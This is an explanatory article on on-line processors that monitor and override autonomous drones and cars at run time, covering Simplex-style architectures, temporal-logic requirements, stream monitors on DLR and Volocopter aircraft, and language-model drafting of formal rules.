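# On-line processors that verify and validate autonomous systems while they run

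## What an on-line processor does and why testing before release is not enough

An on-line processor is the hardware and software that check an autonomous system while it operates and may act on the result. A self-driving car or a drone computes its own commands many times a second. The on-line processor checks those commands and the resulting motion against a set of requirements, and in many designs it can replace a command that would violate one. These checks happen during the drive or flight, whereas engineers complete their tests, simulations and proofs before release.

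"On-line processor" is not an established term, and the engineering literature has several names for roughly the same thing. Computer scientists call it run-time verification when a program checks one actual execution of a system against a formal requirement, whether or not the result triggers any action. Aerospace engineers use "run-time assurance" for an architecture in which a monitor and a backup function keep the whole system within safe limits. A safety filter is a component that changes a proposed command only as much as safety requires, and people who train systems by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) call a similar device a shield. Authors also use "safety monitor", "supervisor", "runtime enforcement" and "watchdog", and they do not distinguish very strictly between these terms.

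### Verification and validation

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial for control engineers by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), gives the usual definitions. Verification determines whether a system meets its requirements ("Did we build the system right?"), and validation assesses whether it meets the needs of its users ("Did we build the right system?"). A system can pass verification and fail validation. For example, a drone may be required to stay 50 metres away from a hospital's helicopter pad, while the helicopters descend along a path well outside that circle. The drone can meet this requirement and still fly into the helicopters' path, so the requirement is wrong.

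Verification carries over to operation fairly directly. A monitor reads positions, speeds and commands and checks whether the current flight meets the requirement. The result covers far less than a proof would, because it holds only for that flight. But it applies to the real machine in the actual weather, while a proof applies to a mathematical model of the machine.

Validation during operation is more limited. A monitor contains only the requirements people wrote into it, so it cannot detect a need they overlooked, but it can check the assumptions behind the design. If the designers calculated stopping distances from a certain braking force, the monitor can compare the measured braking with that assumption. Hobbs and colleagues use the term "model validation" for the question of how well a model represents reality, and they warn that a safety guarantee derived from a model no longer holds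 once the real system departs significantly from it. The title of ModelPlex, a method cited in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026), includes the phrase "verified runtime validation", where validation also means comparing a running system with its model.

In *Self-Verification as the Key Technology for Next Generation Electronic Systems* (2014), Drechsler, Le and Soeken made a bolder proposal, which was to release a system with a component that nobody had managed to verify completely and finish verifying it in the field. Every input first passes through a set of checks, and an exception routine takes over if a check fails. Meanwhile, a monitor records which inputs occur, an analyser uses them to derive a narrower description of the environment, and a verifier tries to prove the component correct for that description. Once a proof succeeds, the inputs it covers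 can skip the checks. Narrowing the inputs could make the proof easier, because designers who know nothing about future inputs have to verify the component for all possible ones, and each extra input bit doubles their number. But the experiment behind the proposal went no further than an 8-bit adder, and past inputs don't guarantee what the next one will be.

### The four parts

For example, a delivery drone may fly beside an airport whose boundary it must not cross. The primary function is the high-performance part, which consists of the route planner and flight controller. It picks a fast path through the wind, saves battery, and includes a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than a written specification. Nobody has verified the whole primary function. The monitor receives the drone's position and velocity and the primary function's proposed command, then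 computes whether the drone could still stay outside the airport after carrying out that command. The backup function is simple and verified, and it brakes the drone to a hover. A switch connects either the primary function or the backup function to the motors.

The monitor cannot wait for the drone to reach the boundary, because the drone needs room to stop. To use invented but realistic numbers, a drone flying at 15 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs 37.5 metres. It can still stop in time if it starts braking 40 metres from the boundary, but a fifth of a second later, at 37 metres, it is too late, even though the drone is still outside the zone and has broken no rule. The switch therefore has to act while the drone is inside the recoverable set (all the states from which the backup function can still keep the system safe), with some margin for delay and wind.

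Hobbs and colleagues treat the monitor, backup and switch together as one mathematical mapping. It takes the state of the system, *x*, and the desired command, *u*<sub>des</sub>, and outputs the actual command, *u*<sub>act</sub>. The mapping has to keep the state within the safety limits and, as far as those limits allow, keep *u*<sub>act</sub> close to *u*<sub>des</sub>. It does not depend on whether the desired command comes from a neural network, a conventional controller or a human pilot, so engineers do not have to verify the processor again each time they change the primary function. ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, builds on the same arrangement.

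### Recording, warning and intervening

Some on-line processors have no switch and only record data or alert a person. An incident over Arizona in May 2016, which Hobbs and colleagues recount, involved recording, alerting and switching. A student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An audible warning in the cockpit called out "altitude, altitude" and later "pull up". The instructor, flying nearby, shouted three times over the radio for the student to recover. These warnings could not help because the only person able to respond was unconscious. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force had begun fitting less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above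 the ground. The system is also required to record data about each automatic recovery.

A monitor that only records can neither help nor harm the current flight, but engineers can use its data afterwards to find out which of their assumptions failed. A warning helps only if someone has the time and judgement to act on it, which is a poor assumption for a vehicle with nobody aboard. A processor that intervenes doesn't depend on a person to respond, but it creates a new hazard because it can move the vehicle itself. The collision avoidance requirements therefore forbid automatic recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause the accident the system is meant to prevent.

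### How long a test would have to last

An on-line processor would be unnecessary if engineers could test the primary function until they were sure of it. They can do this for modest reliability goals but not for those that apply to passenger aircraft, as simple arithmetic shows.

Commercial aviation requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable", which means about one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime. An aircraft carries many critical systems, so the requirement is not unreasonable.

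Now suppose that failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. A system with that rate runs for *T* hours without failing with probability

e<sup>−λ*T*</sup>.

To claim with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no worse than λ, testers need a failure-free run of length *T*, long enough that a system with failure rate λ would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e<sup>−λ*T*</sup> equal to 0.05 gives *T* ≈ 3/λ. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, *T* is about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years of continuous operation by one vehicle. A thousand vehicles would need about 340 years. A single failure during the test raises the required total to about 4.7 billion hours.

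Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did the same kind of calculation at NASA's Langley Research Center for a goal ten times as strict, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single copy of the system would run for about 1.14 million years on average before it failed, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years to produce one failure. One failure is too few to tell a good system from a bad one with any confidence. Butler and Finelli needed three to keep the test's error rates acceptable, which would take the 10,000 copies 342 years.

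One way people have tried to get around this is to extrapolate from the improvement in software during testing. Engineers repair each fault they find and project the trend from the lengthening intervals between failures. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extrapolating the trend, they found that testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the goal, and that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Faults that cause frequent failures are found first, leaving those that rarely cause one. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. Even IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, which recommends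 statistical testing, acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability that way is very difficult, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out.

Testers can also use prior knowledge. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a cautious form of Bayesian inference that combines the miles testers have driven with the confidence they already had. If that confidence was high, the number of extra miles needed can become feasible. But the prior confidence must itself be justified. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts from ignorance and sees *t* hours without failure can claim only about even odds of another *t* hours without failure. To claim a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for a thousand, the observer essentially has to believe that figure before testing starts. Prior experience with the design may justify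 that belief, but the thousand hours of testing do not.

*Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) lists other responses to this problem for automated cars, including using simulation, concentrating on dangerous scenarios, and counting near-collisions instead of collisions. These methods find faults much faster than ordinary driving does. But as evidence for a failure rate, they are only as good as the simulation of the rare events that matter, and data for simulating rare events are the scarcest.

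For cars the target is lower, since it is based on human drivers. According to *Certified Control* (2021), 275 million failure-free miles would support, at 95% confidence, a fatality rate below the human one of about one per 100 million miles. A fleet of 2,500 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, could cover that distance in a little over two years, but all the cars would have to run the same software throughout. Deaths do happen, however, and they increase the distance required. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives a figure of about 5 billion miles under classical statistics for a somewhat stricter rate with 43 deaths during testing, and finds the distances "prohibitively high" under Bayesian methods as well.

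### Learning, updates and open environments

Autonomous systems break that last condition more often than the others. Test evidence applies only to the version tested, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* and *Certified Control* both stress. A repair may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in it except another long run without failure. Such a run is expensive in aviation, where software changes slowly. Sifakis and Harel (2022) observe in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* that car manufacturers now modify critical software by over-the-air updates, so an overnight update can reset the count of failure-free miles to zero.

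Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in the United States note that an autonomous system may modify its own logic after it enters service. If it does, nobody will have tested the version on the road a year later. Most learned components today avoid this problem because they stay fixed between releases, but a fixed network still has no specification that would tell testers which inputs are alike. An engineer who has tested a mechanical part under loads of one and three tonnes can infer something about how it will behave under two. Testers can't rely on the same continuity in software, where failures come from odd combinations of events.

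The environment also changes. A reliability figure describes a product in one environment, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no method for converting it to another. The US Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015) adds that an autonomous system and the other actors in its environment respond to each other, which multiplies the situations a tester would have to cover. It also identifies the lack of verification and validation at run time as a separate gap. It explains that the human operator had until then served as monitor, kill switch and recovery mechanism, which would stop being feasible at higher levels of autonomy.

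An on-line processor reduces the testing needed because it splits the safety claim into two that can be tested separately. Suppose the drone's primary function heads into the airport once in 10,000 hours, and the processor fails to stop it on one such occasion in 100,000. If these failures are independent, the drone enters the airport once in a billion hours. By the formula above, supporting these two figures takes 30,000 failure-free flight hours for the primary function and 300,000 failure-free staged approaches to the boundary for the processor. A company with a modest fleet and a good test rig can do both, and after an update it has to repeat only the 30,000 flight hours.

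The calculation depends heavily on failures being independent. Butler and Finelli point out that if two programs fail together once in ten million hours, a test would have to run for more than a thousand years to have a reasonable chance of observing it. Designers therefore have to base their case for independence on how they built the system. The calculation also requires a primary function that is already fairly reliable, and Hobbs and colleagues say explicitly that run-time assurance does not replace confidence in the part it guards. Sifakis and Harel, who describe the trend from correctness at design time towards assurance at run time, still regard simulation and testing as the only realistic way to validate an autonomous system as a whole. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a scheme in which testing and verification before release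 and assurance at run time depend on each other. Testing supplies the monitor's thresholds and a list of known failure modes, verification supplies the limits the monitor enforces, and the run-time layer handles whatever these did not anticipate.

### From watchdogs to Simplex

The idea of using a small machine to check a large one is older than autonomous vehicles. In the early 1980s, the concern was that a hardware fault or programming error would make a computer malfunction without stopping it. Lu described a way to detect such errors in 1982, called structural integrity checking. Tahoori (2017), in the lecture series *Reliable Computing I*, explains that the compiler gives each block of a program a signature and inserts instructions that send the signature to a separate watchdog when the block runs. The watchdog stores the permitted order of the blocks and detects an error if, for example,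 it receives block 4's signature after block 1's when the program has no path between them.

*Concurrent system-level error detection using a watchdog processor* (Mahmood, McCluskey and Ersoz, 1985), from Stanford, had the watchdog evaluate assertions, which are statements that should hold of the main computer's work at a given moment. It described special versions for telephone exchanges and digital flight controllers. *The Watchdog Task* (Ersoz, Andrews and McCluskey, 1985) made the watchdog a piece of software that could share a processor with the program it checked, which is cheaper but gives up the physical separation. *Concurrent error detection using watchdog processors* (Mahmood and McCluskey, 1988) surveyed the field. The appeal of a watchdog was that it could catch many errors by following the flow of control and the use of memory, with less hardware than a second copy of the whole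 computer.

A watchdog of this kind can establish that a program runs as written, but it can't detect that the program, running as written, is steering into a wall. For that the checker needs a model of the physical system, which the Simplex architecture of the 1990s supplied. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, originally wanted to let factories upgrade their control software without stopping the line. The standard protection, three identical computers that vote, didn't help with upgrades. If one computer was upgraded, the other two would outvote it, and if two were upgraded with software that contained a bug, they would outvote the one that still worked correctly.

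They let the components differ, provided each satisfied the same requirements on the plant's behaviour. A trusted safety controller backed up the new, possibly faulty one and took over when the plant left its permitted states. To demonstrate this, they balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base, and invited audience members to rewrite the controller while it ran, with any bugs they liked. These changes could improve performance but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the architecture to a process for depositing thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

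Sha later summarized the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with a program that sorts a list. The program has a fast sorting routine that nobody has been able to verify and a slow one that has been verified. The fast routine is allowed to rearrange the items but not to add, delete or alter any. When it finishes, a verified check goes through the list once to confirm that the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast routine exceeds its time limit, the program uses the slow routine instead. The output is therefore always correct, however bad the fast routine is. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which uses the control laws of the older 747, in service for more than 25 years, as a backup for its sophisticated flight control software. In flight, often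 nobody can tell whether a single command is correct, but the checker can still determine whether the aircraft would remain within the limits that the simple controller can handle.

Run-time verification developed separately, among computer scientists who wanted a method lighter than a full proof and more rigorous than ordinary testing. Lee, Kannan and others published "Runtime assurance based on formal specifications" in 1999, a paper that *Runtime Consultants* (2025) cites. The name "runtime verification" came from a workshop in 2001. At NASA's Ames Research Center, Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu developed a tool that looked for deadlocks in Java programs and checked single runs against formulas in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. This tradition contributed precise languages for requirements and automatic methods for turning them into monitors, while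 the backup came from the Simplex tradition.

Current systems draw on both, and they have extended the Simplex pattern well beyond the pendulum. *GURU* (2026) applies it at several levels of an engineering system, with learned software agents as the primary function and a rules engine as the switch. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) has the monitor check whether a car can still complete its mission after a command, whereas earlier work on driving concentrated on immediate dangers such as collisions. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which Sha wrote with Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, identifies the limited performance of verifiable monitors as the main bottleneck. It derives conditions under which a monitor may safely use the outputs of the learned components it checks. Run-time assurance has usually prohibited this.

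## Writing requirements that can be checked during operation

Before a monitor can check anything, someone has to turn a concern such as "keep the drone out of the airport" into a condition that a program can evaluate many times a second. For a long time, published standards gave little help with this. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) said that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications that a tool could check. Engineers now have tools for most of the steps, and language models can draft the formal rules, but a person still has to decide whether a rule is the right one.

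### From a hazard to a rule

Writing requirements begins with a hazard, an event that could cause harm. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes an inspection rover whose 28 requirements came from a hazard analysis of its components. For the delivery drone beside the airport, the hazard is crossing the boundary.

Next, engineers choose signals that the drone can measure. They replace "too close" with distance to the boundary, computed from the drone's position and a map, and "too fast" with speed. Then they add numbers and a time limit, so the requirement becomes "if the distance to the boundary falls below 50 m, speed must drop below 5 m/s within 3 s." In setting the time limit, they assume the drone can brake hard enough to meet it. A drone that brakes at 3 m/s² slows from 12 m/s to 3 m/s in 3 s, which is 2 m/s below the speed limit. Finally,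 the engineers translate the requirement into formal logic, and a tool generates the monitor from the formula.

A rule can fail because it uses the wrong signals. Farrell and colleagues also worked on a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages in orbit. One requirement was that the vehicle and its target must never have the same position. Taken literally, this rule would miss almost every collision, because two bodies touch while their position coordinates still differ. A usable version needs a measured distance and a threshold.

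### Always, eventually and since

Temporal logic adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if–then". "Always *p*" means that *p* holds now and at every later moment. "Eventually *p* within *t* seconds" means that *p* holds at some moment between now and *t* seconds from now. "*p* since *q*" means that *q* held at some earlier moment and *p* has held at every moment after it, as in "the rotors have been off since the drone landed". Its counterpart for the future is "*p* until *q*".

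Logicians abbreviate "always" as G and "eventually" as F, and write the time limit below the operator. The drone rule then becomes

G ( *d* < 50 → F<sub>[0,3]</sub> *v* < 5 )

where *d* is the distance in metres and *v* the speed in metres per second. In words, at every moment of the flight, if the distance is below 50, then the speed is below 5 at some moment in the following three seconds. Without the G at the front, the rule would apply only to the first moment of the flight.

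Engineers can also write the rule in terms of the past. The rule is then violated if the distance was below 50 m three seconds ago and the speed has been 5 m/s or more ever since. The monitor detects a violation at the same moment with either version, but this one refers only to data the monitor has already received. Several monitoring tools use such past-time formulas for this reason.

### Signal temporal logic and the margin

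Signal temporal logic (STL) applies these operators to measured quantities that change over time. At first, its verdicts were only true or false. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) credit Donzé and Maler with later adding the robustness value, a number that measures the margin by which a signal meets or breaks a rule. The value is positive when the rule holds and negative when it does not.

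The value follows from the structure of the formula:

- The margin of *v* < 5 is 5 − *v*, and the margin of *d* < 50 is 50 − *d*.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest margin over the moments it covers, and "eventually" takes the largest.
- For "*p* since *q*", take each past moment and find the smaller of two numbers, *q*'s margin at that moment and *p*'s lowest margin after it. The value is the largest result.

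"If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B". The margin of the drone rule for a check that starts at time *t* is therefore

ρ(*t*) = max ( *d*(*t*) − 50, max<sub>*t* ≤ *s* ≤ *t*+3</sub> (5 − *v*(*s*)) ),

and the margin for the whole flight is the smallest ρ(*t*).

In the following invented data, the drone approaches the boundary at 12 m/s and starts to brake at 2 s. It decelerates at 2 m/s² instead of the 3 m/s² the designers assumed, and hovers after 8 s. The monitor takes one sample per second and starts a new check with each sample.

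| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Verdict at once | Final verdict | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 12 | true | true | +20 |
| 1 | 58 | 12 | true | true | +8 |
| 2 | 46 | 12 | not yet known | false, at 5 s | −1 |
| 3 | 35 | 10 | not yet known | true, at 6 s | +1 |
| 4 | 26 | 8 | not yet known | true, at 6 s | +3 |
| 5 | 19 | 6 | not yet known | true, at 6 s | +5 |
| 6 | 14 | 4 | true | true | +5 |
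| 7 | 11 | 2 | true | true | +5 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | true | true | +5 |

At 0 and 1 s the drone is more than 50 m away, so the speed limit does not apply, and the margin is the drone's distance beyond 50 m. At 2 s the distance is 46 m and the three-second deadline starts. The best margin for this check so far is −4, because the drone is four metres inside the 50 m zone. It is still −4 at 3 s, rises to −3 at 4 s as the drone slows, and reaches −1 at 5 s, when the speed is 6 m/s. The deadline then expires and the verdict is false. With the brakes the designers assumed, the speed at 5 s would have been 3 m/s and the margin +2.

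The later checks all succeed, because the speed falls below 5 m/s at 6 s. But the margin of an "always" rule is the smallest margin from any check, so the whole flight has a margin of −1. The drone still stops safely, 10 m short of the boundary, but the failed check gave early notice of weak brakes.

The margins in this table can't be compared directly, because +8 is in metres and −1 is in metres per second. Engineers can make them comparable by first dividing each quantity by a typical value. Sampling also introduces an error. The drone crossed the 50 m line at about 1.7 s, but the first sample below 50 m came at 2 s, so the monitor's deadline was a third of a second too late. At the true deadline, the drone's speed was 6.7 m/s.

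### True, false and not yet known

A monitor observes only the part of a run that has already happened. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) gives the usual definition of a monitor's three verdicts. The verdict is true if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the property, and false if every continuation violates it. Otherwise, the verdict is not yet known.

By this definition, the drone rule as a whole can become false during a flight but never true, because the drone might still break it on a later approach. "Eventually the drone lands" becomes true at touchdown and cannot become false before then, because the drone could still land later.

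A monitor can never decide whether a system meets some requirements. Suppose a robot must keep returning to its charger indefinitely. The robot may still return after a long absence, and it may stop returning after a hundred returns, so the monitor can neither refute nor confirm the requirement. If the requirement sets a time limit, such as at least one return in every 40 minutes, the monitor can detect a violation.

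A property can also be decidable on some runs and not on others. In one of Ferrando and Cardoso's examples, either event 1 comes first and event 2 eventually follows, or event 3 comes first and event 4 recurs forever. A run that starts with event 1 gets the verdict true as soon as event 2 occurs. A run that starts with event 3 never gets a verdict, and researchers call such a beginning an "ugly prefix".

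Most work on run-time verification excludes properties with ugly prefixes, which are partial runs after which a monitor can never reach a verdict. Ferrando and Cardoso argue for using these properties anyway, with a monitor that stops once no verdict is possible and frees its memory and processing time. To build the monitor, a tool translates the formula and its negation into two state machines, one for runs that could still satisfy the property and one for runs that could still violate it, and combines them. The monitor stops when it reaches a state in the combined machine from which no path leads to true or false. Stopping the monitor makes sense for a robot with a small computer, but for a safety requirement it is usually better to ask the requirement's author to add a deadline.

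### From structured English to flight code

Few of the people who understand a hazard can write temporal logic. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets them write requirements in a restricted form of English called FRETISH. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) places FRETISH midway between ordinary language and full formality. A FRETISH sentence has up to six fields: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response.

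NASA's Monitoring ICAROUS project planned to connect FRET to a drone. ICAROUS is software that lets an unmanned aircraft fly beyond its operator's sight, avoid obstacles and keep its distance from other traffic. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) follows one rule through the whole chain of tools: in flight, the aircraft must stay at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from an intruder. In FRETISH, the scope is flight mode, the component is the aircraft, the timing is "always", and the response is that the distance exceeds 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically.

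FRET turns this into forward-looking and past-time temporal logic formulas and draws a diagram that shows the author when the rule applies. Ogma, a prototype program, passes the past-time formula to Copilot, a run-time verification framework, which generates C code that runs in predictable time and memory. Ogma also writes the small application that collects the necessary data from ICAROUS and handles violations. When the monitor finds a violation, it alerts the operator, who has to bring the aircraft back to a safe state.

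Experts made a small mistake in translating even this one sentence into a formula. The English version permits a separation of exactly 250 feet, while the formula requires more than 250. The difference would not cause a crash.

The project was still in progress when Dutle and colleagues described it, so they reported no flight results and mainly discussed obstacles. People writing requirements in FRET can give variables any name, but a monitor needs each name to correspond to a real signal in ICAROUS, so someone had to list every mode, system and signal first. Operators normally install ICAROUS once and change only settings between flights, but new requirements meant new monitor code, which would require a fresh installation each time. Dutle and colleagues suggested common monitors with adjustable numbers as a partial solution. They also noted that existing settings imply requirements, so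 software could read a maximum altitude from the settings file and generate the matching requirement automatically.

Work with General Electric gives some evidence that this approach saves time. Rezvani (2024), in *Automatic Co-Synthesis of Hardware and Software Safety Monitors for Embedded Systems*, used FRET to generate monitors for drones that must stay inside a permitted area and outside two exclusion zones. One rule requires the drone to take corrective action if its current course would take it out of the area within two time units but not within one, and to continue until the danger has passed. Another requires an urgent manoeuvre when the breach is only one unit away. Development was 2.3 times faster than with General Electric's usual method, in which engineers modelled the algorithm and generated hardware code from the model.

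Farrell and colleagues describe in more detail what writing in FRETISH involves, drawing on four case studies. An industrial partner supplied 14 requirements for an aircraft engine controller in ordinary language, along with 20 test cases. After discussions with the partner's experts, there were 42 requirements, and the additional 28 spelled out cases that the original sentences had left vague or omitted. The partners found that FRET's diagrams helped them see their own system differently.

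The case studies also exposed limits of the language. FRETISH cannot express "for every sensor", so the team used a naming convention to mark groups of sensors. If a requirement's author leaves out the timing field, FRET defaults to "eventually". That is risky in a monitor, because a requirement with no deadline can never become false during operation. For the grasping arm, 17 of 20 requirements either used "eventually" or left out the timing.

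### Stream monitors on German aircraft

Temporal logic suits rules about order and deadlines, but it is clumsy for averages and for comparisons between sensors. Researchers at Saarland University and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) instead used a stream language called Lola and its successor for real-time data, RTLola. Input streams carry the sensor readings, output streams are computed from other streams, and a trigger raises an alarm when a condition holds. With three short lines of RTLola, a monitor can warn when the current height differs from the two-minute average of the altimeter readings by more than 50. Other tools, including R2U2, use a relative of STL directly on unmanned aircraft.

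Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues spent about a year introducing Lola into DLR's fleet of unmanned aircraft (*Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, 2018). They interviewed the engineer responsible for each component, wrote the rules together, and checked them against logs of known flights. Data arrived 50 times a second. One rule detects jumps in the GPS signal by comparing the distance between two successive GPS positions with the distance the aircraft could have flown at its measured speed. If the GPS distance is more than a metre longer, the monitor flags the signal as invalid.

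Lola rules can refer to future values, which the monitor must wait for, and a rule that needs an unlimited wait could fill the memory. Most of the DLR rules did not need unlimited waits, so their monitors used a fixed amount of memory. Checking logs of flights lasting up to 15 minutes took seconds and used less than 1.5 megabytes. In tests on a real flight computer with a simulated world, the control modules kept running at 50 cycles a second with the monitors active. Adolf and colleagues found writing the specifications "extremely difficult and expensive", but considered the gains in debugging and documentation well worth it.

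In the 2020 study, Baumeister and colleagues replayed old flight logs of superARTIS, a DLR helicopter, through a monitor that processed them as it would live flight data. The monitor detected all twelve times the helicopter crossed the edge of its permitted area. A second recording came from an aircraft pushed by hand across an enclosed backyard, where walls reflected the satellite signals and the GPS speed was wrong by up to 1.5 m/s. The monitor reported 113 violations by the GPS module alone and raised another 36 alarms because the GPS and the motion sensors disagreed.

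Many of the 113 violations had the same cause, too few satellites, so the count overstates the number of separate faults. The backyard test also affects how to interpret the twelve crossings, because a geofence rule uses the estimated position. If that estimate is bad enough, the monitor will report a false crossing or miss a real one. Any rule that relies on sensors should therefore be accompanied by rules that check those sensors.

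Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, applied the method at Volocopter, a company that develops electric aircraft. Under one rule, a remote-control computer that loses its connection to the main controller must switch to the second controller within 200 milliseconds. Another rule predicts a geofence breach by computing the distance to each edge and the time left before the aircraft reaches it.

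The Volocopter team refined its rules using log files, then ran the monitors against simulated systems, then on the actual hardware, and ran some of them during a test flight of a cargo drone. The monitors' connections changed at every stage, from text files to network messages, but the rules had to stay the same because any edit would have invalidated the earlier checks. The team's main lesson was to keep the rules strictly separate from the code that connects them to each environment. On the test flight, the monitor only informed the pilot on the ground, and the team left automatic responses for later.

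RTLola can also express "for every" requirements, which Farrell and colleagues had trouble with in FRETISH. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) builds a detect-and-avoid specification that handles any number of other aircraft, with no limit set in advance.

### Drafting rules with language models

The next step would be to translate requirements from ordinary English instead of restricted English. Early translators matched controlled sentences against patterns, but large language models are now the most common approach, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). Their measured accuracy depends heavily on what counts as a correct translation.

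In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six general-purpose models 15 requirements from real specification documents. Each model translated each requirement five times, and people judged all 450 formulas by hand. The share correct on a single attempt ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. Depending on the model, 87% to 93% of requirements had at least one correct formula in five attempts, but someone who can read temporal logic has to pick it out. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

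The most common error, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. In 23 cases the formula could be true even though the system had violated the requirement, so a monitor using it could miss a hazard. Results were worst for a short sentence that permitted manual override except under two named conditions, where only 17% of single attempts were correct. A typical wrong answer was "if neither condition holds, override is permitted". This places no restriction on override when one of the conditions does hold, so the monitor would not report an override that the system should have blocked.

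Automatic checks catch few of these mistakes. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translator whose formulas were grammatically correct 93.7% of the time but had the intended meaning only 27.8% of the time. Software confirmed that 86.2% of the formulas were well formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true. At least two thirds of the formulas that passed these checks were therefore wrong. The older general models in the same comparison scored 15% at best. This test was much harder than Newcomb and Ochoa's, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

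Part of the difficulty is matching words to real signals, as Dutle and colleagues found in ICAROUS. *GinSign* (2025) separates this skill from getting the logical structure right. Two earlier translators got the structure right 95 to 100% of the time. Only one of them also tried to match the terms to the system's vocabulary, and its accuracy fell to 74% on traffic lights, 59% on search and rescue and 39% in a warehouse. *ReasonSTL* (2026) adds that most translators handle only true-or-false statements, whereas STL also needs physical units, thresholds and time scales. The drone rule has two thresholds and a deadline, and an error in any of them would produce a valid formula for the wrong requirement.

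*Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) reports better results when a language model first rewrites the requirement in FRETISH, a structured form of English. It cites another study in which an intermediate step of this kind raised correctness by 18 to 43%. Engineers can also read and correct the FRETISH version more easily than a formula. On present evidence, language models are useful for drafting requirements, but it is unsafe to pass their output directly to the monitor.

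### When the monitor is correct and the rule is wrong

A monitor that evaluates its formula correctly can still fail to protect people if the formula is flawed, and the drone rule has several flaws. A drone at 20 m/s covers 50 m in 2.5 seconds, so it can cross the boundary while the verdict is still "not yet known". A drone that drifts across at 4 m/s meets the rule with a margin of at least +1, even inside the airport. The rule also ignores direction, so a drone flying away from the airport at 12 m/s causes a false alarm. And because speed only has to drop below 5 m/s at some moment in every three seconds, a drone could meet the rule by slowing down briefly and then speeding up again.

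A careful reader can find most of these problems by asking what the rule permits. The engineers could fix them with simple changes, such as adding a rule that the distance must always stay above zero, making the deadline depend on speed, and requiring the drone to stay slow until it has left the 50 m zone. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend particular care with "if–then" formulas and suggest a tool that draws a formula as a timeline for people who do not read logic.

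Running a rule on data finds errors that readers overlook. In Adolf and colleagues' published specification, the fuel formula computes the fraction of fuel *used* since the recording began, yet the monitor warns that fuel is low when this number is below 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1. Replaying a single flight would reveal the mistake in the first second, because the number is zero at the first sample and all three warnings, including the urgent one to refill, appear on a full tank. Each warning appears only once, so none follows when the tank actually runs low.

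Baumeister and colleagues tested each Volocopter monitor on recordings that should satisfy its rule and on others that should violate it. They found that most timing problems show up only when the monitor runs against a simulated system. Farrell and colleagues ran their monitors for the grasping arm in simulation and on a physical test bed, and found and corrected bugs in the requirements themselves.

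A simulation does not have to be very realistic to be useful. Luckcuck cites a study in which all but one of 33 bugs from a robot's field test also occurred in a crude simulation. But the researchers already knew about those bugs and could set up the right conditions. Simulation helps less with situations nobody has thought of. Adolf and colleagues consider such situations a frequent cause of failure in flight, when unforeseen events invalidate the assumptions behind the requirements.

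## Deciding when the backup must take over

The delivery drone beside the airport must start braking while it is still inside its recoverable set, the states from which the backup function can keep it safe. To build a monitor that ensures this, designers must work out where that set ends and how much margin to leave before its edge.

### States that are still recoverable

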